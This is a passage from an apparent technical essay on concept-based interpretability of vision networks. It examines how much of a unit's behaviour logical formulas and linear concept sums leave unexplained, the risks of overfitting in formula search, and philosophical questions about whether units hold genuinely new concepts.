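The simulator is certainly responsible for some of what is left unexplained. Replacing it with a weaker model lowered the ResNet-50 score from 0.38 to 0.30, although the units and explanations were the same. It also has trouble with words such as "leporid", the name of the family that includes rabbits, which puts the annotation-based explanations at a disadvantage. If a simulator couldn't recognise pets and gave each of the four pictures a 0.5 for "pet", the correct explanation, 2 × dog + 1 × pet, would predict 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. "Dog" alone gives the same predictions and leaves the same 20 percent unexplained, so one can't tell from the score alone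 whether a label is missing or the simulator measures it badly.

Still, the simulator can't be the only cause of the low scores, since some units in the two vision transformers (ViTs) scored above 0.9. The choice of vocabulary made only a modest difference. ResNet-50 scored 0.34 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 0.38 with the 8,438 concepts and 0.36 with a list of 20,000 common English words, which lacks some of the precise names needed to describe ImageNet pictures.

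Researchers still use simulation. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model writes a one-sentence explanation of a feature that an SAE extracted from a vision model, for instance that it responds to green vegetation. The language model then predicts the feature's activation on an image patch from a caption. Captions leave out a lot of visual detail, which could also cause a low score.

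### Why logical and linear remainders can disagree

The same unit can have a large linear remainder and no logical remainder, or the reverse, partly because the logical remainder depends on the threshold, the activation a unit must reach to count as firing. The table shows how well "dog" alone fits the unit's firing on the same four pictures at different thresholds.

| Firing means activation above | Pictures where the unit fires | Exact formula | IoU of "dog" alone |
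|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pet dog, stray dog, pet cat | dog OR pet | 2/3 |
| 1 | Pet dog, stray dog | dog | 1 |
| 2 | Pet dog | dog AND pet | 1/2 |

When the label "pet" is missing, the linear remainder is 20 percent regardless of the threshold. The logical remainder disappears at the middle threshold because the mask removes exactly the differences that "pet" would explain.

Interactions between concepts have the opposite effect. Suppose a different unit fires only for pet dogs, with activations of (1, 0, 0, 0). "Dog AND pet" is a perfect logical explanation. The best weighted sum is 0.5 × dog + 0.5 × pet − 0.25, which predicts 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 and leaves a third of the variance unexplained. If a unit fires for the stray dog and the cat but not for the pet dog, a weighted sum of "dog" and "pet" explains none of its variance. In both cases the vocabulary contains every concept involved,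 and variance is left unexplained because a weighted sum can only add the concepts' separate effects.

A sum describes other units much better than a formula does. If a unit adds up five bathroom objects with equal weights, a sum of five labels describes it exactly. If the threshold requires at least three of the five objects, a formula that lists the possibilities needs ten combinations of three.

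Correlated labels also affect the two remainders differently. Suppose that ten pictures include four pet dogs, one stray dog, one pet cat and four objects that are neither dogs nor pets, and that the unit is again 2 × dog + 1 × pet. If "pet" is missing, the best weight for "dog" rises from 2 to 2.6, and only 8.6 percent of the variance stays unexplained, compared with 20 percent in the original four pictures. The unit responds to pets just as before, but because most of the dogs are pets, the larger weight on "dog" captures much of the effect of "pet".

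Any label that correlates with a weighted sum's errors can improve it, since the sum can give a loosely related label a small weight. A formula has to include a label completely or not at all. Adding a label with OR raises IoU only if the ratio of firing to silent pixels in the area it adds is higher than the current IoU. Many labels that would slightly improve a sum don't meet this condition.

The two remainders also differ because Mu and Andreas compare masks pixel by pixel, while Oikarinen and Weng average over each picture. So a unit that responds to beds but fires a little beyond their edges can have a poor IoU and an almost perfect correlation.

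### Residuals of directions

Linear methods can also explain a direction (a list of numbers giving each unit's weight) in a layer. Each label then becomes a direction too, and the remainder is a vector that researchers can examine.

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) applies this to the last step of an image classifier. The network has a weight vector wₖ for each class k, such as "living room". The score of class k is wₖ·a plus a constant, where a is the vector of activations that the picture produces in the previous layer. The network chooses the class with the highest score.

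To obtain a direction for each concept, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activations. They did this for 660 objects and object parts in Broden. A classifier's weights, after they subtract an average and scale the result to length one, give the concept's direction q. They then write

wₖ = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

and add concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the shortest r. They allow only positive weights because a negated concept is harder to understand. The vector r is the residual, and keeping it in the equation makes the explanation of each score complete:

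wₖ·a = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a

In one picture that a network classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8 percent of the score, "sofa" 9.3 percent and "table" 6.3 percent, while the residual contributed 40.2 percent. In a picture of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21 percent and the residual 46 percent.

For a ResNet-50 trained on places, the mean residual was 65.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the concepts, but that depends on what the percentage measures. They describe it as the magnitude of the residual. If that means the length of r relative to the length of wₖ, then r accounts for only 43 percent of wₖ's squared length. Squared length corresponds more closely to unexplained variance, and by that measure the concepts account for more than half.

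Some residual was also hard to avoid. This layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, and 660 directions can cover at most 660 of them. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast vocabulary might leave a residual, since the network's decisions may depend on visual features that match no natural human concept. This is the possibility of a new concept, but their experiment doesn't test it. The limits on the number of concepts and on the sign of the weights could leave a residual too. (Researchers who looked for new chess concepts in the program AlphaZero based their novelty score on a comparison of reconstruction errors.)

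A short residual vector r can still have a large effect on the output, because its contribution is r·a, which also depends on the activations a. Take a class with weights w = (10, 1) and a single concept with direction (1, 0). The concept gets a weight of 10, and the residual is (0, 1), which has about a tenth of the length of w and 1 percent of its squared length. If a picture produces activations (0.1, 5), the concept contributes 1 to the score and the residual contributes 5.

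Even a small residual can decide the network's output. If "living room" and "hotel lobby" each score 10 from walls, sofas and tables, and their residuals add 0.1 and 0.3, the network outputs "hotel lobby" only because its residual is larger.

### Writing embeddings as sums of words

But a large residual may make little difference to the tests that researchers run. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) decomposes the vectors, or embeddings, that CLIP computes for pictures. CLIP is a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a word's embedding can be compared directly with a picture's.

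Their vocabulary contains 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in a large collection of image captions. They dropped near-duplicates, along with phrases whose embedding was close to the average of their two words. CLIP's embeddings of the remaining terms form the columns of a matrix C. For a picture with the embedding z, SpLiCE finds the non-negative weights w that minimise

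‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The penalty λ controls how many words get a weight above zero. In most of the experiments, between 5 and 20 words did. For pictures of curly-coated retrievers, the main terms included "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe the breed quite well.

The rebuilt embeddings point in noticeably different directions from the originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from a vocabulary of random vectors. Yet they did nearly as well as the originals in zero-shot classification, which assigns each picture to the class whose name has the closest embedding. With 20 to 35 words per picture, accuracy fell from 90 to 86 percent on one set of pictures and from 67 to 66 percent on another, and stayed at 96 percent on a third. The biggest drop was from 92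 to 83 percent, on a fourth set.

Bhalla and colleagues believe the part left over is mostly non-semantic "noise", such as the effects of lighting and camera position. The results fit that view, but zero-shot classification compares pictures only with the names of classes, so it can detect a loss only if the loss affects something with a name. If CLIP had a concept that people have no words for, SpLiCE could discard it and the accuracy might not change.

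Some of the residual was clearly due to missing labels rather than noise. Many ImageNet classes are animals that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary, performance on ImageNet increased significantly.

Another part of the residual may come from the assumption that embeddings add up. Bhalla and colleagues tested it by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The mix of the two original embeddings that best matched the combined image's embedding was nearly even, with average weights of 0.48 and 0.45. But its cosine similarity to the real embedding was only 0.76, which leaves about 42 percent of the squared length unexplained. The blank background and the pictures' smaller size probably caused some of the mismatch, but the test shows that the residual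 can be large even in a simple case where both ingredients are known exactly and no label is missing.

Images and text also occupy different regions of CLIP's embedding space. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, which makes images and words easier to compare. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that image and word embeddings have different geometries, so no weighted sum of word embeddings can fully rebuild an image's embedding. If they are right, part of SpLiCE's residual comes from this difference rather than from a new concept or a missing label, and a larger vocabulary won't remove it.

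GRACE learns a rotation that moves the word embeddings towards the picture embeddings, along with weights for rebuilding the picture embeddings from them. The rebuilt embeddings don't have to match the originals exactly, but each should be closest to its own original, and any two should be as similar to each other as their originals were. The misfit therefore concerns the relations between pictures, so its size isn't comparable with the residual of a single picture under SpLiCE.

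*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) instead applies SpLiCE to text embeddings produced by prompt learning, which adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt's words to improve CLIP's classifications. Because these embeddings and the vocabulary both come from CLIP's text encoder, a gap between image and text embeddings is less likely to explain whatever SpLiCE leaves over.

Other recent work decomposes the network's weights, which removes the dependence on a probing dataset. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) take the matrices that CLIP's attention heads use to move information between parts of a picture, and split each one into its main directions. They explain each direction as a sparse, non-negative sum of words. They point out that the single closest word can mislead when the vocabulary has no exact match. For example, a direction for "a red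 apple" might be labeled only "apple" or only "red".

Gentile and colleagues' algorithm starts with the word closest to the direction, subtracts the part that word explains, and looks for another word to fit the residual. A standard version would always choose the word closest to the residual, but this can produce an incoherent set of words, so their algorithm also rewards words similar in meaning to those already chosen. One direction came out as "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. The algorithm may therefore pass over an unrelated word that would have explained more, so a stronger preference for coherence tends to leave a larger residual.

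## Does a small remainder show that a unit holds nothing new?

A small remainder does not by itself show that a unit holds nothing new. A formula can fit a unit closely just because the search had so many formulas to choose from. Even when the fit is real, the formula may describe a category that people have never used, although they had words for all of its parts.

### With enough labels, a formula can fit anything

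Suppose a unit fires on three unrelated pictures out of a thousand, and no other picture has exactly the same labels as any of the three. A formula can then single out each one by listing the labels it has and excluding the ones it lacks. Joining the three descriptions with OR gives a formula that is true of exactly those pictures, so its IoU is 1 and there is no remainder. Because this formula amounts to a list of the pictures where the unit fires, the same method works for any firing pattern, including a random one.

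A long formula could fit a unit by listing the label combinations on which it fires, and this doesn't take many labels. Fifteen yes-or-no labels have 32,768 combinations, which in principle could give each of the 22,210 pictures in ADE20K a different one. La Rosa and Gilpin mention in passing that the highest IoU a formula can reach would converge to 1 if formulas could have any length. But no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels, so if a unit fires on only one of them, some error remains however long the formula is. La Rosa and Gilpin's search also uses each label only once, which rules out most lists of this kind.

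Sentences are easier to tell apart by their labels than pixels are. The labels for the language network that Mu and Andreas studied recorded which of 2,000 words appeared in each sentence, and few sentence pairs match another pair on all of these words. Some of the improvement they saw beyond 30 labels may therefore come from formulas that pick out individual sentence pairs.

Weighted sums have the same problem. A sum with as many independent labels as pictures can match any set of activations exactly, and one with fewer labels still fits some of the noise. On average, k labels fitted to random activations on N pictures explain k/(N − 1) of the variance. If Oikarinen and Weng had fitted all 8,438 of their concepts to 20,000 pictures without a penalty, they would have explained about 42 percent of the variance of a unit with random activations.

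A short formula can't list a unit's pictures one by one, but there are so many short formulas that some will match the unit by chance. The 1,198 labels and three operators in La Rosa and Gilpin's study give 15.4 billion formulas of up to three labels. If a unit fires at random on 10 of 1,000 pictures and, for simplicity, each formula is also true of 10 random pictures, any given formula will probably share no pictures with the unit. The best of 1,198 formulas will typically share two, for an IoU of 2/18, or 0.11. Among 15.4 billion formulas, more than a hundred should share five, for an IoU of 5/15, or 0.33.

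That is over three times the average that Mu and Andreas reached with ten labels, even though this unit detects nothing. More data shrinks the effect. If the unit fires on 1,000 of 100,000 pictures and each formula also matches 1,000, the best of the 15.4 billion formulas scores only about 0.02. Real formulas also share labels, so the search has fewer independent chances of finding a high score by luck than this example assumes.

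### Telling a real fit from a lucky one

The usual safeguard is to limit the number of labels, most often to three. But the limit is arbitrary, and IoU can't help choose it because longer formulas almost always score higher. In the four networks that Makinwa and colleagues tested, three-label formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for at least 99.8 percent of the units.

They proposed detection accuracy as a check because the search doesn't optimise it. Detection accuracy is the share of pictures containing the labelled thing in which the unit fires somewhere on that thing. By this measure, the single label was better for 56 percent of the units in a ResNet-18 and 38 percent in AlexNet. When they stopped the search as soon as detection accuracy no longer improved, 245 of the ResNet's 512 units kept a single label.

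This isn't a clean test for overfitting, though, because detection accuracy is itself biased. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires for all pets. The label "cat" gets a perfect score because the unit fires on every cat, even though it also fires on dogs.

Other measures suggest that longer formulas are a smaller improvement than their IoU implies. La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in each picture except the labelled region and compared the unit's activations with its activations on the full picture. The average similarity was 0.62 for single labels and 0.57 for three-label formulas, although the three-label formulas had the higher IoU, which La Rosa and colleagues attribute to their length. The difference in similarity is small compared with the variation between units, but it doesn't suggest that longer formulas capture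 more of what drives the unit.

A more principled safeguard is to penalise every label in a formula. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest complete record of the data, counting both the explanation and a list of its errors. Picking one formula out of 15.4 billion takes about 34 bits, while recording which 10 of 1,000 pictures a unit fires on, without any formula, takes 78 bits. The table compares some alternatives for that unit. The three-label formulas are each true of 10 pictures.

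| Description of the unit's firing | Bits for the formula | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, just a list of 10 pictures | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| Lucky three-label formula, right about 5 of the 10 | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Good three-label formula, right about 9 of the 10 | 34 | 13 | 47 |
| Exact formula that uses two labels to single out each picture | 235 | 0 | 235 |

The lucky formula adds more to the description than it removes, so the principle rules it out. It rules out the exact formula by an even wider margin, even though that formula has an IoU of 1.

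The most direct test is to search for a formula on some pictures and score the winner on others. On fresh pictures, the lucky formula's IoU would drop from 0.33 to about 0.005. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend keeping the two sets separate for this reason, and Oikarinen and Weng tested their linear explanations with such a split. Comparable measurements for logical formulas seem scarce, so it is unclear how much of the published IoU scores comes from overfitting.

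Theory gives some idea of how large the problem could be. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the search for an explanation as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that matches a human concept, while the search looks for a concept that matches a unit. This lets them adapt results from learning theory. If the inputs are independent random samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured IoU of every candidate formula is within

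r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2m )

of its true value. Here |C| is the number of candidates, and m is the number of inputs where the unit fires or the formula is true.

The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of |C|, so searching vastly more formulas takes only moderately more data. For a margin of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, testing a single formula chosen in advance takes about 740 such inputs. Searching all 15.4 billion takes about 5,400, and searching every formula of up to ten labels takes about 17,000.

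That is reassuring for large datasets, but a margin of 0.05 is about as large as many of the IoU scores. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 25 times as many inputs. Pixels in the same image also aren't independent, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of pixels.

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by comparing the fit with that of a unit that can't have learned anything. The untrained networks of La Rosa and colleagues, which produced the default labels, provide one such baseline. Researchers can also pair each of a unit's masks with the wrong picture and rerun the whole search many times. They need to move whole masks, because scattering the individual pixels would break up the patches that real activations form and make the chance score too low.

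### A significance test for explanations

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method with a built-in significance test. INVERT uses no masks or thresholds. It reduces a unit's response to a picture to one number, usually the average of the activation grid, and scores a formula by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the unit is more active on a random picture where the formula is true than on a random one where it is false. A score of 1 means the unit separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. A beam search looks for the formula with the highest AUC.

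AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard way to test whether one group of numbers tends to be higher than another. Bykov and colleagues can therefore report a p-value against the hypothesis that the true AUC is 0.5. For one unit in a vision transformer, a poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's explanations had p-values below 0.005.

However, the test assumes a formula chosen in advance, and INVERT picks the best of many. Its vocabulary for ImageNet has 1,473 labels (1,000 classes and 473 broader categories), so about seven single labels would reach p < 0.005 by chance even for a unit that responds to none of them. After such a search, a p-value must be far lower than 0.005 to be significant.

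Many of INVERT's fits are strong enough to rule out luck. For one ResNet-18 unit, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 on 50,000 pictures. The formula is true of 150 of them, so if the unit were unrelated to the formula, the AUC would have a standard error of about 0.024. The score is 19 standard errors above chance, which a search through a few billion formulas would not produce by luck.

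But a fit far better than chance can still leave a lot unexplained. An AUC of 0.96 means that, on average, 4 percent of the other pictures activate the unit more than a picture of one of these vehicles does. That is about 2,000 pictures, compared with only 150 that fit the formula, so most of the pictures that strongly activate the unit could show something else.

Bykov and colleagues noticed that narrow formulas tended to score highest. When they required the same unit's formula to cover at least 0.5 percent of the pictures, the AUC fell to 0.92, and at 1 percent it fell to 0.82.

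Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by randomly deleting half of the labels for each unit's correct concept, which should lower the score. IoU fell for 94 percent of the units, but AUC, which INVERT uses, fell for only 53 percent. An explanation can therefore miss half of what a unit detects and often keep almost the same AUC, so a high AUC is weak evidence that little is left over.

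INVERT does well at naming units whose concept is already known. Each output unit of a classifier or segmentation network has an assigned class, so Bykov and colleagues could check how often each method identified it.

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN | Segmentation | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Classification | 19.2% | 73.2% |
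| GoogleNet | Classification | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | Classification | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The classification networks put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it compares shapes within a picture, while the networks' output units give only one number per picture. The masks also came from rough boxes around the objects. INVERT, too, named the wrong class for 13 to 27 percent of these units, although the right label was in the vocabulary.

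### Definable, but still new

Suppose a formula passes all these tests and fits a unit perfectly. It may still describe a category that nobody has thought of.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Written as a formula, grue is "(examined before t AND green) OR (blue AND NOT examined before t)", where t is a certain time. Every part of the formula is familiar, but nobody sorts things this way.

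Most formulas in a search are like "grue" in this respect. A large English dictionary has several hundred thousand words, so even if each one matched a different three-label formula, over 99.9 percent of the 15.4 billion formulas would have no word. Many of these are pointless, such as "pool table AND NOT igloo", but some could be useful. People knew about weight and height long before the 1830s, when Adolphe Quetelet divided weight by the square of height to get what is now called the body mass index. New combinations of known chess ideas would be new in the same sense.

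Networks can also form such combinations. Bykov and colleagues took three units from a vision transformer, which responded to boats, houses and lakesides, rescaled their activations to run from 0 to 1, and used the lowest of the three as a fuzzy AND. The result recognised boathouses better than any of the three units alone. Someone who knew about boats, houses and lakesides but had never heard of a boathouse could learn something from such a unit, even though a three-label formula describes it.

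Goodman's example also shows that the length of a formula depends on the vocabulary. "Bleen", the reverse of "grue", covers blue things examined before t and green things not examined before t. In a language with words for grue and bleen but not for green, "green" would need the long definition "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". So a short formula shows only that a category is simple in terms of the labels that someone chose to include. A formula in a radiologist's vocabulary could be short and still describe something that most people have no concept of.

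Scholars have long disputed whether learning can also produce concepts that aren't combinations of earlier ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that it can't. In his view, learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about what the concept applies to, and the learner can't form that hypothesis without already being able to represent the concept. He concluded that learning can combine concepts in new ways but can't extend what the learner can in principle express.

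The psychologist Susan Carey argues the opposite in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), and her main example is number. Young children can keep track of three or four objects exactly and roughly estimate larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. They learn to recite the number words before they know what most of them mean, then slowly work out "one", "two" and "three". Eventually they realise that each next word in the list means one more object, which gives the remaining words a meaning. Carey holds that they couldn't have built this concept of number from the concepts they started with.

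In 2006, Lance Rips and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this account. They pointed out that what the children observe would also fit a number system that starts over after some large number. The children must already know something that rules this out, and Carey's account doesn't explain what.

Whether Fodor or Carey is right, a unit with a small remainder may still hold something new. If Fodor is right, people could in principle have expressed whatever the formula describes, but they may never have done so. If Carey is right, the unit might also detect something that no combination of existing concepts defines. A formula that matched the unit's firing would then pick out the same examples without defining what the unit detects.

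### Same examples, different concept

Two concepts can easily pick out the same examples in a limited dataset. IoU compares sets of pixels, so two concepts that cover the same pixels get the same score, even if they mean different things. If a dataset contains only things examined before t, "green" and "grue" apply to exactly the same pictures. A unit that detected grue would fit the label "green" perfectly, with no remainder to suggest that the label was wrong.

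Bykov and colleagues found a more ordinary case in a ResNet-18, where INVERT labeled one unit "African chameleon". Networks trained on ImageNet are known to rely on Chinese watermarks in some of the training pictures, but the dataset had no label for them. When Bykov and colleagues added 50 pictures with Chinese text laid over them and 50 with Latin text, the unit's best label changed to "Chinese text" and its AUC rose to 0.99. The gap in the vocabulary was only a missing label, but nobody would have suspected from the words "African chameleon" that the unit responded to writing.

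Testing on fresh data may not expose such a mistake. Yan and colleagues imagine a network for chest X-rays with a unit that seems to detect lung opacity, a sign of pneumonia, but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If the opaque lungs in the dataset all come from that hospital, the wrong explanation will also fit new images from the same sources. Yan and colleagues' bounds wouldn't help, since they apply only to inputs drawn from the same population as the probing dataset.

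### What a good short formula does rule out

If a short formula of familiar labels keeps predicting a unit's firing on fresh data, the simplest explanation is that the unit detects roughly what the formula describes. This is evidence against a new concept, and its strength depends on the formula. If the single label "dog" predicts the unit's firing across a wide variety of new pictures, the unit is unlikely to be detecting anything unfamiliar. If the formula needs three labels, the unit is still unlikely to be responding to something existing words can't express, but the combination itself may be new to people.

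The fresh data should include cases where the formula and rival explanations make different predictions. To check that a unit responds to dogs and not to the lawns they stand on, researchers need pictures of dogs indoors and of empty lawns. Mu and Andreas did something similar when they painted blue water into a picture, which separated two things that their formula treated differently. Explanations that nobody has thought of, such as an unfamiliar concept, are harder to test this way.

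A label can also fit a unit well overall but miss a rare concept. If a unit fires on all 1,000 pictures of dogs in a dataset and on 10 pictures of something that nobody has a concept for, the label "dog" has an IoU of 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. The remainder is 1 percent of the firing, but all of it comes from the new concept.

So far, explanations fit few units well enough for any of this to matter. Linear explanations exceed a correlation of 0.9 only for some units in vision transformers, and a correlation of 0.9 still leaves 19 percent of the variance unexplained.

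## What causes a large remainder, and how much of it do extra labels remove?

Mu and Andreas suggested three causes for unexplained behaviour: noise, mistakes and concepts missing from the annotations. Extra labels can help only with the missing concepts. They can't help with several causes that other researchers have pointed out, such as unsuitable pictures and units that respond to the absence of something.

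### Noise, mistakes and missing labels

Noise is firing that follows no pattern, so no concept, old or new, would account for it. Mistakes are harder to define. If a unit fires for dogs and occasionally for wolves, it may be a dog detector that sometimes makes mistakes or an accurate detector of dogs and some wolves, and the firing is the same in both cases. Fodor raised this difficulty about thoughts in the 1980s and called it the disjunction problem.

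We need a standard other than the firing itself to call it a mistake, and the network's task can provide one. If the network has to tell dogs from wolves and gets the answer wrong when a unit labelled "dog" fires for a wolf, it is fair to call the firing a mistake. If the same firing helps the network recognise wild animals, the label was probably too narrow.

The clearest case of a missing label is the unit that fires on vertical rails. The search had no label for rails, so it combined three objects that have them, giving "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". This formula makes both kinds of error, because "cradle" covers the bedding as well as the bars, and vertical rails on other objects are left out. Adding more objects with rails would cover more of the unit's firing, but it would also cover more areas that aren't rails.

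People clearly have this concept, since Mu and Andreas could name it from the pictures. They put 28 of the 128 units they inspected in the same group as this unit, so gaps in the vocabulary may affect about a fifth of the units in that layer.

This way of counting would miss new concepts, though, because Mu and Andreas had to recognise what a unit's pictures had in common. If a unit responded to something nobody recognises, its pictures would have looked unrelated, and Mu and Andreas would probably have put it with the 40 polysemantic units.

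### Coarse grids, missing relations and absent things

Enlarging a unit's activation grid can blur it considerably. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each unit in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has a 7 by 7 grid of activations, so each activation corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide.

IoU drops most for thin objects. If a rail 4 pixels wide runs through one of these squares and the unit's mask fills the whole square, the IoU is 4/32, or 0.125, even if the vocabulary has the label "vertical rail" and an annotator traced the rail perfectly. For an object that fills a block of 4 by 4 squares, a mask that extends half a square too far on every side still has an IoU of 16/25, or 0.64.

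Each activation also depends on a much larger part of the image than the square it maps to, so a unit can fire beside the thing it responds to. That firing then counts as unexplained in the score.

The lack of spatial relations in the formulas can leave an even larger remainder. For the earlier example of a unit that fires only for boats below a bridge, "boat AND bridge" doesn't help, because Mu and Andreas apply AND to individual pixels, and a pixel that belongs to a boat rarely belongs to a bridge too. If 3 of 10 equally sized boats are below a bridge, the best available formula may be "boat", with an IoU of 0.3, and more object labels won't help. La Rosa and Gilpin credit Harth's *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas* (2022) with extending the method to relative position.

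A unit can also respond to what a picture lacks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation:

f(x, concept present) < f(x, concept absent)

A network can produce such a unit by giving it a negative connection from another unit that detects the concept, as long as something else activates it. For example, a unit could compute ReLU(s − t), where s measures features of Irish setters and t measures features of Sussex spaniels. It would respond to a setter, but the response would weaken as the picture contained more spaniel features.

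NOT in a formula excludes pixels that have a given label, which is different from saying that the labelled thing suppresses the unit. "Setter AND NOT spaniel" is true of every pixel on a setter, even if a spaniel is standing next to it. If the spaniel silences the unit, the whole setter counts as false coverage. A formula can also contain NOT simply because the unit happens not to fire where a label applies, without the labelled thing suppressing it.

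Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression in classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From what activates the unit most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
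| From what activates the unit least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches cut the activation by about two thirds in VGG-19 and four fifths in ResNet-50, although a patch covers only about 5 percent of a standard picture. Random patches had little effect, so covering part of the picture can't explain the drop. In a vision transformer, the least activating patches also lowered the activation more than random ones did, but the difference was smaller.

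Hesse and colleagues then tried patches showing the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method puts after NOT. For units whose explanations include such a concept, the average activation in VGG-19 was 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch of the excluded concept. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with either patch.

This shows that a formula with NOT usually doesn't describe what suppresses a unit. The formulas may still be correct. "Water AND NOT blue", for example, concerns the colour of the water itself, which a blue patch in the corner doesn't change.

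Linear explanations can also miss suppression. Hesse and colleagues point out that Oikarinen and Weng use activations after ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A concept that strongly suppresses a unit then looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

The concepts in Hesse and colleagues' patch examples are ordinary. Units that help identify one dog breed, such as the Border Collie, often respond to the absence of features from a similar breed, such as the Leonberger. If such a unit has a large remainder, the vocabulary may already include every concept involved.

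### The wrong pictures

The choice of probing dataset can change a unit's explanation completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, once with 19,733 pictures from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both collections of annotated photographs within Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled with both, 60 got very different labels.

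| Unit | Best label with ADE20K | IoU | Best label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The first two differences are harmless, but the other three would lead to quite different ideas about what the unit detects. Both columns use the same network, so a large change in the score is not evidence about what the network has learned.

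Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is how common each concept is in the two datasets. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of Pascal pictures but only 0.5 percent of ADE20K pictures.

This difference matters a great deal because the usual threshold makes every unit fire on 0.5 percent of the pixels, whatever the pictures show. Suppose a unit fires on every dog, and dogs fill 4 percent of each picture they appear in. In Pascal, dogs would make up 0.48 percent of all pixels, so "dog" could reach an IoU of 0.96. In ADE20K, they would make up only 0.02 percent, so "dog" could reach at most 0.04. The other 96 percent of the unit's mask would come from whatever else activates it most, and the search would return a label for that instead.

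Polysemantic units could also explain the conflicting labels, since a unit might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored the label from one dataset on the other, and the IoU was usually below 0.04. But the dog example shows that a label can score that badly just because the thing it names is rare, so this check doesn't rule out polysemantic units.

They recommend probing a network with pictures similar to those it learned from. Otherwise, units can be labelled with things absent from those pictures. In La Rosa and Gilpin's bird network, "pool table" had an IoU of 0.328, more than six times the average for the strongest activations, and "car" reached 0.22, although neither appears in the bird photographs. The units may have responded to some colour or shape that pool tables share with birds or their surroundings, but the label doesn't identify it.

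When the dataset's pictures differ from the network's usual inputs, the units that appear best explained may have the least useful explanations. A large remainder is equally hard to interpret, because the dataset may contain none of the things the unit normally responds to.

### Letting a model draw the labels

Until recently, probing a bird network with bird photographs required someone to outline every relevant concept in every photograph. La Rosa and Gilpin avoid this with a segmentation model, a network that divides a picture into labelled regions. An open-vocabulary segmentation model accepts any words the user supplies, including words for things that were not labelled in its training data, because it builds on models such as CLIP, which represent words and pictures in the same space.

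Their method has three main steps and an optional fourth:

1. The user writes one or more lists of concepts. A list might contain species, colours or parts of the body, and no concept may appear in two lists.
2. The segmentation model goes through the pictures once for each list and gives every pixel the most likely concept on that list. The program turns the result into one binary mask per concept.
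3. The program divides each unit's activations into five ranges, as in Clustered Compositional Explanations, and uses beam search to find the formula with the highest IoU for each range. Formulas have up to three labels, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT.
4. The user inspects the formulas and pictures, changes a list if something seems to be missing, and runs the program again. Only the changed list needs new masks.

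A pixel can have several labels only if they are on separate lists, because the model can give it just one label from each list. Putting "animal" and "cat" on different lists lets a cat's pixels have both labels.

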